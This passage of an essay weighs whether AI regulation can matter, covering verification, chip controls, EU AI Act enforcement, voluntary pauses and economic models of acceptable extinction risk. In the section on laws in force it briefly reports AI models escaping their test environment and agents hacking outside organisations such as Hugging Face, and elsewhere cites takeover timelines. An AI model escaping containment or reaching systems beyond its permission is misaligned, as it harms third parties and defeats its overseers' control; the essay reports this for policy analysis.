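*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, makes the most careful case that regulation will change little. Steven Koonin, a physicist, doubts that rules can restrain the development of ever stronger models, which is happening in many countries at once. He does not object to rules on how people use AI within a country, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis.

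Koonin's main worry is verification. Making a nuclear weapon takes large plants and rare materials, which inspectors can visit and count. Biological weapons are harder to monitor, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI offers inspectors nothing comparable, because a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone who has the finished model's files can copy them in seconds.

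He also expects governments to cheat. They have repeatedly signed climate agreements and missed the targets, and AI could bring them military as well as economic advantages. Democracies with open research would comply visibly, while authoritarian states would comply only when it suited them. Limits on AI would also be hard to sustain domestically. Unlike giving up nuclear weapons, they might mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, so oncologists and farmers would join the companies in opposing them.

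In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools.

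Legislation may also be too slow to affect the outcome. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. A parliament that started drafting a bill today would probably not pass it in that time.

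These are good reasons to expect rules to fall short, but Koonin doesn't conclude that they would have no effect. He asks which policies can "shape outcomes at the margin". His answers include requiring American laboratories to keep detailed safety records for a government body to inspect, and making narrow international agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. He would have no reason to propose these policies if he accepted premise 2.

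### What inspectors could check

The history of arms control supports both Koonin's pessimism and his refusal to give up. Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded nuclear inspectors for a time, and several countries have broken the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Koonin nevertheless credits non-proliferation with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, and describes the chemical weapons ban as "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them now. Treaties aren't the only reason, since American protection also persuaded some allies not to build their own. But if arms control contributed even a little, it affected the risk of nuclear war, even between governments that were preparing to destroy each other.

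Aguirre (2025) argues in Chapter 8 of the online book *Keep the Future Human* that AI inspectors could count specialised computer chips. Software crosses borders easily, but training the most capable models takes a great many chips that are expensive and extremely hard to make. The chips could also carry security features like those in mobile phones. A chip could report its location, block connections to chips outside an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence.

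Koonin says that nobody could tell the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from a weather forecast. This may well be true, but people who fear superintelligence are most worried about larger models. The buildings that house the very largest training runs are easy to find, but it is hard to know what goes on inside them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on stronger models, and that an independent auditor check the figures.

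Chip controls would still miss some AI development, because many chips without such features are already in use and improving methods reduce the computing needed for the same result. Cheap copies of today's strongest models will probably spread eventually, regardless of the law. A rule on the largest training runs could still give hospitals and power companies some extra months to prepare before everyone has a dangerous ability, and that time affects how much damage the ability does.

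### AI laws already in force

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act dates from 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Non-European companies must also comply to sell in Europe.

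The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only three weeks later. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office expected companies to have drafted the required documents, appointed a representative, and either signed a code of practice or met its terms another way. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, had found the supervision very cooperative until then. A slow legislature can thus create an office that acts fairly quickly, which partly answers the complaint about Treebeard.

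The first serious case also showed how much the law can miss. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Gao Ya (2026) reports this complaint and other weak spots in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for enforcement. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

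By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their security and safety practices in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims.

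China has binding rules on generative AI services, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-made content, some of them in force since 2023. They deal mainly with what people see and publish, so they are weak evidence about whether rules can prevent extinction. But China introduced them while competing with the United States on AI, which counts against the view that competition makes all regulation impossible.

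In the United States, most AI law comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Koonin counts some 370 AI-related measures introduced in state legislatures this year. By contrast, a federal executive order of December 2025 tried to override state rules. Another in June 2026 invited companies to share models with federal evaluators but stated that it should not be read as creating a licensing system. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

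There is no good public evidence yet that any AI law has made a company cancel or redesign a model because of catastrophic risk. The clearest changes companies have made in response to regulation are modest. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content, and OpenAI, one of the signatories, has extended its hidden watermarks to audio, though it might have done so anyway. Labels, safety plans and incident reports don't stop a dangerous model by themselves, although regulators can't do much about incidents unless they hear about them.

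In June 2026, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. This was the most forceful government action of the year, and it wasn't an ordinary application of any of these laws. It is unclear whether it lowered any extreme risk, because a company can still use a model it can't sell to build the next one. It does show that a government can stop a leading AI company from selling its best product.

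### Slowing down voluntarily

In late November 2026 the companies themselves took some steps. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

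Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new leading model for research on stronger ones. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the group's model to the waiting periods and also finds modest delays, since researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

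| Step | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
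| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| Capping research on stronger models at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year to the start of explosive progress | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they could all be wrong in the same way. They also measure only delay. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from building stronger models to safety work, which could reduce the risk without delaying anything. Still, the same group that expects two or three days of delay from one voluntary step expects a year from an audited cap, so the small estimate is better evidence about that step than about rules in general.

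OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. So far this is only a proposal, and it depends on rivals agreeing.

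These steps show that a leading company can slow down a little without collapsing, and that its executives no longer treat the pace of AI as fixed. They don't show that legislators would pass a binding rule, or that China would follow it. The main change under a binding rule would be that competitors had to slow down too, and these steps don't show how much companies would slow down in that case.

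An example with invented numbers shows how a rule can change the outcome. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 5 units of benefit, and if both race, each gets 2. A company that races while the other slows down gets 6 and leaves the other with nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they both race and end up with 2. Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 3 units on any company that races. Racing alone brings 3 instead of 6, and racing together brings −1 instead of 2, so each company does better by slowing down. They end up with 5 each and nobody pays the fine. The example assumes that the regulator catches every company that races, which again depends on verification, and that it can enforce the law against both companies.

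Forecasters who have considered the politics think a real slowdown is possible. Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, will delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a year or more. If such a delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a 19% chance of it would lower the expected risk by 19 in 10,000.

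### How rules could make things worse

Koonin's strongest objection is that rules could hand the lead to less careful developers. If Western companies obey and others don't, he argues, regulation is "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". How serious this is depends on how long the rules delay American companies. With a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, they would probably still be ahead after a two-month delay, but almost certainly not after a two-year delay unless China slowed down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back.

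A laboratory that disliked its regulators could move abroad or publish its models for anyone to use. Koonin contrasts this with banks, which can't easily leave because they need charters and access to the central bank. But AI companies depend on customers, and a rule on selling in a large market would still apply to them if they moved. Such a rule would be less effective against a company or an army that builds a model purely for its own use.

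Rules can also concentrate power. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a dangerous model, with a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power despite "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. The chip controls that Aguirre describes raise the same worry more sharply. A system that can switch off a rogue laboratory's computers can also switch off a newspaper's or an opposition party's, so it matters a great deal who controls it. MacAskill and Assadi's world government is the extreme case.

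According to a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, slowing AI works only if countries do it together, and "a bad implementation can make things worse". This is a reason to choose rules carefully, but it does not support premise 2.

### Inevitability as a sales pitch

Some critics think talk of an unstoppable technology serves the people who are building it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly run the companies racing to create it, and calls their forecasts "politics masked as predictions". O'Sullivan argues that these forecasts make the executives look like reluctant guardians of humanity who need vast amounts of capital and very little regulation. The forecasts also draw attention away from people whom AI already affects, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates.

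A forecast can be self-serving and still be correct. Some of the people who expect superintelligence soon have nothing to sell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants the companies to stop, wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it couldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Those with a commercial interest are also divided. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing in September, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed.

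O'Sullivan's suspicion is more useful when applied to claims that regulation will inevitably fail. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He may be right, but his company is one of those that would have to stop, so it would be odd to take his word for it. Aguirre argues instead that not building powerful AI is in a sense easy, because building it takes enormous and expensive computations.

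Claiming that a race is inevitable can also make it so. Suppose that, in the example of the two companies, racing alone brought 4 units instead of 6 and there were no fine. Each company would then do best by doing whatever it expected the other to do. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If everyone is convinced that the race is unstoppable, everyone races, and the prediction comes true. The mathematician Olle Häggström has "no patience" for people who call a halt impossible, and considers their fatalism self-fulfilling.

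### Whether only a halt would work

Häggström is among those who think moderate rules are nearly useless because the situation calls for a halt. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (Häggström, 2026), he lists three main ways to escape catastrophe: AI progress hits a severe technical obstacle, aligning AI with human interests turns out to be much easier than expected, or governments stop the race to superintelligence, either permanently or until there are guarantees that continuing is safe. He argues that people who oppose a halt are implicitly relying entirely on one of the first two, and should say how likely they think those are.

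MIRI goes further and expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. They reject premise 2 more firmly than supporters of moderate rules do, because they think one particular rule could decide whether humanity survives.

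Their disagreement with Amodei is about how much slowing is enough. Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's call for pacing to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and slowing down that little doesn't help if the car still goes over the edge.

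The metaphor assumes that the driver will never find the brakes or a map. If extra time allows researchers to make AI safer, a short delay has some value even when it is probably too short. Suppose that safety work needs between zero and twenty more years, with every length equally likely. Each year of delay within that range then raises the chance of finishing in time by five percentage points. A delay of two or three days adds about one in three thousand, more than the one in ten thousand that saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The calculation is generous because it assumes that safety work continues at full speed during the delay. If that work requires the strongest AI, slowing AI would slow it too.

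Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down by other means. This plan at least accounts for Koonin's worry about defectors. It is weakest on the negotiation, because the two governments would have to agree on limits that each could check. The governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

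## How much caution is worth when the stakes are extreme

A slowdown as long as the one Lifland and his colleagues have in mind would also postpone the benefits of advanced AI. Several economists and one philosopher have put the danger and the benefits into a single calculation. Most of them accept something close to premise 1, because in their models AI either kills everyone or makes people far richer or longer-lived. They disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is about 0.001% in some versions of their models and above 90% in others.

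### Why great wealth may not justify a small risk

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. A second bathroom improves a family's life less than the first did, and a tenth hardly improves it at all. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of what people consume adds the same amount to their well-being, and if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

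In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares these gains with the value of being alive. The figures that American policymakers use imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. We can therefore give a year of life today a value of 6 and death a value of 0. With risk aversion of 2, the first doubling of consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 6.5, the second adds 0.25, the third adds 0.125, and no number of doublings can raise the total above 7.

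Suppose AI offers infinite wealth but might kill everyone at the start. The gamble is worthwhile only if 7 multiplied by the probability of survival is more than 6, so the risk has to be below one in seven, or about 14%. The same calculation for smaller gains gives these limits:

| Consumption if AI goes well | Highest acceptable risk with risk aversion of 1 | Highest acceptable risk with risk aversion of 2 |
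| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% |
| 400 times today's | 50% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain extinction | 14% |

These limits assume that people would never get richer without AI. In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With risk aversion of 2, this growth provides about half the benefit of infinite wealth, so the limit halves to 7.1%. If AI brings growth of 10% a year instead of infinite wealth, the limit is 4.9%. With risk aversion of 3, the limits are 2.6% for infinite wealth and 1.9% for 10% growth, but with risk aversion close to 1 they are 93% and 35%.

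Jones also considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but could cause extinction in any year it runs. Running it for another year is worth it as long as the growth exceeds the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. At a risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, so society should go ahead. At 2%, the loss is 12%, so society shouldn't start.

As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption. At a 1% annual risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With risk aversion of 1, that takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer but have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk run. Jones says the annual risks are "completely made up", so the results are useful for understanding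 the trade-off, not for deciding what to do.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that most empirical estimates of risk aversion are above 1, which favours caution. But these estimates describe individuals, and Growiec and Prettner warn that they may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

Growiec and Prettner arrive at a far lower limit on acceptable extinction risk than Jones. In their baseline, risk aversion is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and a benefit counts for 3% less for each year of delay. Under these assumptions, developing this AI is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With risk aversion of 1 the limit would be 45%, and with 2 it would be about 0.001%.

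The 0.28% limit depends heavily on an assumption about how far people now live above subsistence. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results fit only if people now consume about 47,000 times that amount, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. Present life is then already close to the best that more consumption could make it, and a year of it is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses six times. Using Jones's figure and leaving everything else unchanged raises the limit to about 16%. The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is far above 0.28% and well below 16%.

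### What safety is worth paying for

The models' results differ less on spending money on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita.

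In Jones's baseline, which doesn't count future generations, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and even an entire year's GDP would remove only a quarter of it. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, still without counting future generations. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs.

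In the other third of the runs, the best policy was nearly always to spend nothing. This happens when the danger is very small or when money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, for example, spending nothing becomes best if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective. Premise 2 is an extreme version of the second case. To defend it, someone would have to show that safety research and regulation are ineffective, a factual claim that doesn't follow from the size of the stakes.

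Growiec and Prettner calculate what society should be willing to pay to remove the risk completely. Their low estimate of the danger is a 1% chance of extinction when AI takes over and another 1% chance fifty years later. Even with risk aversion of 1, people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid it. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the figure is 87.5%. These results depend much less on the survival level than the 0.28% limit does. But they assume complete safety, which nobody knows how to provide, so Jones's figures are a better guide to what to spend.

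### Longer lives and the case for hurrying

The case for accepting risk is much stronger if AI also makes people live longer. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10%, Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

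*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for moving fairly quickly. Bostrom, who proposed Maxipok, considers only people alive now in this paper, not future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution nearly everyone alive today will die within decades, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for them. Bostrom compares AI development to an operation for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

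People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400 years. Launching it would raise life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 97%, because the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 would then be more than 40. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would raise life expectancy if the risk were below 33%.

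Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction in the formula can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The 97% limit would therefore allow a launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every hundred and gave the other three 1,400 years each, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would want that. Bostrom treats the calculation as a starting point, and in a later version each extra year of life adds a little less value than the one before. In that version, if waiting made AI no safer, launching would be worthwhile at a 50% risk of extinction but never at 80%.

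### The cost of a month's delay

In practice, the choice is usually between developing AI sooner and developing it later. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If utopia would prevent most of these deaths, delaying it by a month would result in about 5 million more. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay has to lower the probability of extinction by 5 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points, to prevent as many deaths in expectation as it causes.

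That is a large number of deaths but a fairly small change in risk. In the earlier example of safety work that needs anywhere from zero to twenty more years, a month of delay raises the chance of finishing in time by about 0.4 percentage points. If leaving the work unfinished meant extinction, the delay would save nearly seven times as many lives as it would lose. If AI could prevent only a quarter of those deaths, the reduction in risk needed to break even would fall below 0.02 percentage points.

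The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's six-week delay. If it actually postpones both dangerous capabilities and cures by two or three days, it leads to about 400,000 more deaths and has to lower the risk by only 0.005 percentage points to be justified.

Bostrom's timing model strikes this balance for longer delays. Safety work lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying at a fixed rate. The best delay, in years, is then:

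> Best delay = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the starting risk of extinction, *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the result is negative, waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20%, more than nine years for 50%, and zero for 5%.

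Bostrom assumes that one in 40 people (2.5%) dies each year, because a constant risk of that size gives people 40 more years on average. But that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are far from the end of their lives, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With the actual death rate of about 0.75%, the best delay at a 20% starting risk grows from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but over the next decade it will stay much closer to 0.75% than to 2.5%. At a 5% starting risk the best delay is still zero, so the correction doesn't remove the case for speed when the danger is already low.

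Bostrom's more detailed model supports a pause late in development. Safety researchers learn most once they can study the system that companies want to release, so a month's pause at that stage reduces the risk more than a month's pause now. At a 20% risk, the best pause ranges from none to about 16 months across his eight scenarios. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach advanced AI quickly and then take care before they release it.

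He also describes how a badly designed pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, which would then receive less public scrutiny. Chips could keep improving while AI development stopped, so AI would advance abruptly when the pause ended. A moratorium meant to be brief might become permanent.

A reader on the forum LessWrong called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a technically correct calculation with "close to zero relevance for policy", but expected people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration. The paper says that it doesn't imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain from early cures than most people alive, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

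### Who takes the gamble

Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for higher consumption. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off therefore has a reason to prefer a faster schedule.

But Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives to make these decisions, rather than the old, the sick and the poor. They think these leaders' and executives' careers suggest unusually little fear of risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger, because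 selfish developers would respond by launching sooner. A rule that sets the acceptable level of risk would stop them from cancelling out the safety gains.

### Counting future generations

Extinction looks much worse if people who haven't been born yet also count. A month's delay still means about 5 million deaths, but extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives. If 800 billion more people would otherwise be born, then to be worthwhile the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.0006 percentage points, a hundredth of the earlier figure. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, on this view, even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

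Jones finds that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too.

This second result compares launching AI now with never launching it. If a rule only postpones AI, later generations still get their longer lives and lose little from a few years' delay. The 91% figure is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a pause.

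Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that democratic governments can't use reasoning about the distant future as a guide, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's spending model, which counts only people alive today, supports this conclusion.

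### Other ways to get the benefits

Another objection to these calculations is that the world could still improve in other ways if superintelligence didn't arrive soon. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* to include growth from sources other than AI, which makes high risks harder to justify.

If ordinary research or weaker AI systems could cure the main diseases of old age, far fewer people would die during a delay to superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, and imagines people becoming confident that the rate of ageing will fall by 90% within five years. Their expected risk of death over a 50-year wait for safer AI would then be no higher than over a ten-year wait at today's death rates. In one of his scenarios with a 50% starting risk, a steep fall in deaths before launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

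Bostrom doubts that weaker AI will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. He may be right about the next few years. But a law could limit the training of the strongest general models while leaving researchers free to use AI to design drugs.

Some safety measures don't slow development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a rule that would make AI companies move some of their computing power from serving customers to safety research, while their work on stronger models continued as before. Customers would get slower or weaker services, but a cure that depended on a stronger model would not be delayed.

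### Setting limits before the facts are known

Extra time only helps if safety researchers can use it well. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how much this matters by imagining a regulator who promises that the risk of losing control of AI will never exceed about 1% a month. The regulator also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival country doesn't catch up.

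In Gan's scenario, the final stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed, so the rule allows at most 30 months for it. Without new safety knowledge, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times, and each halving takes about three months even if the company devotes all its computers to it. Together, the halvings take about 17 of the 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month limit.

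One policy can keep them if safety research is a little more productive than that minimum. The company first works only on safety, then develops its models at the original speed. Its computing power keeps growing during the wait, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to follow the original schedule, and can use more of the rest for safety. When safety research is only just productive enough for this policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

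The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, whose judgements also underlie the previous section's estimates of delay, so the scenario is only as reliable as those judgements. The ceiling would be hard to enforce, because outside assessors would have to measure the danger itself, which is much harder than counting chips. Gan also notes that a pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger model, but not the danger from models people already use.

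Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that delaying the adoption of a powerful technology can be best when some of its harms are irreversible, and Joshua Gans has studied adoption while society is still learning about the harms. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of 30. Adopting it at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 8 but reveals whether the technology is harmful in time to reject it, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

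If people can discover a technology's harms only by using it, they can start on a small scale. For example, a trial in a few schools would limit the damage from a bad tutoring program. A small trial would offer less protection against a system that could escape from its first user, so people have to learn about the most extreme risks through tests before release.

Bostrom adds such tests to his model and lets the launch date depend on the results. People are better off with testing in all eight of his scenarios. In one, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. A rule requiring tests can therefore speed up a launch as well as delay it, if the people in charge act on the results.

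### What to do about a 5% risk

To compare the models, suppose that launching advanced AI today has a 5% chance of causing extinction.

| Model | Main assumptions | Launch at a 5% risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jones | 10% growth, risk aversion close to 1 | Yes (limit 35%) |
| Jones | 10% growth, risk aversion of 2 | No, but only just (limit 4.9%) |
| Jones | The same, and AI halves the death rate | Yes (limit 29%) |
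| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1.5 | No (limit 0.28%) |
| Growiec and Prettner | The same, with Jones's value of life | Yes (limit about 16%) |
| Bostrom | AI cures ageing, and the risk falls by 10% a year | Yes, at once |
| Bostrom | AI cures ageing, and the risk falls by 50% a year | Yes, after about seven months |

With the same 5% risk, the right policy could be anything from an immediate launch to a ban that lasts until AI is far safer. It depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, how much longer AI would let people live, and how fast safety research advances. Economists still argue about the first, and nobody knows the other two. A strict rule could therefore be one of the best laws ever made or a mistake that leads to millions of deaths. Either way it would matter a great deal, so the models don't support the claim that regulation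 is pointless.

The case for caution is stronger for some rules than for others. A halt of many years is worthwhile only if the risk is high and safety research can use the time, or if we give great weight to future generations. Measures that reduce the risk without much delay are easier to justify, because they don't force a choice between the risk of extinction and deaths from ageing. AI companies have too little reason to pay for such measures, since most of the people they endanger are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. The tax would slow AI a little, but in most of the ten million runs of his model, the research would be worth at least 1% of GDP a year.

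## Deciding on rules when nobody knows the odds

The calculations in the previous section need a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. The median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. According to Frazier, Lina Khan put the chance of a cataclysm at about 15% in 2023, when she led the American Federal Trade Commission. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the odds.

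Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes this from ignorance, in which people can't even list the outcomes. AI probably involves some of both.

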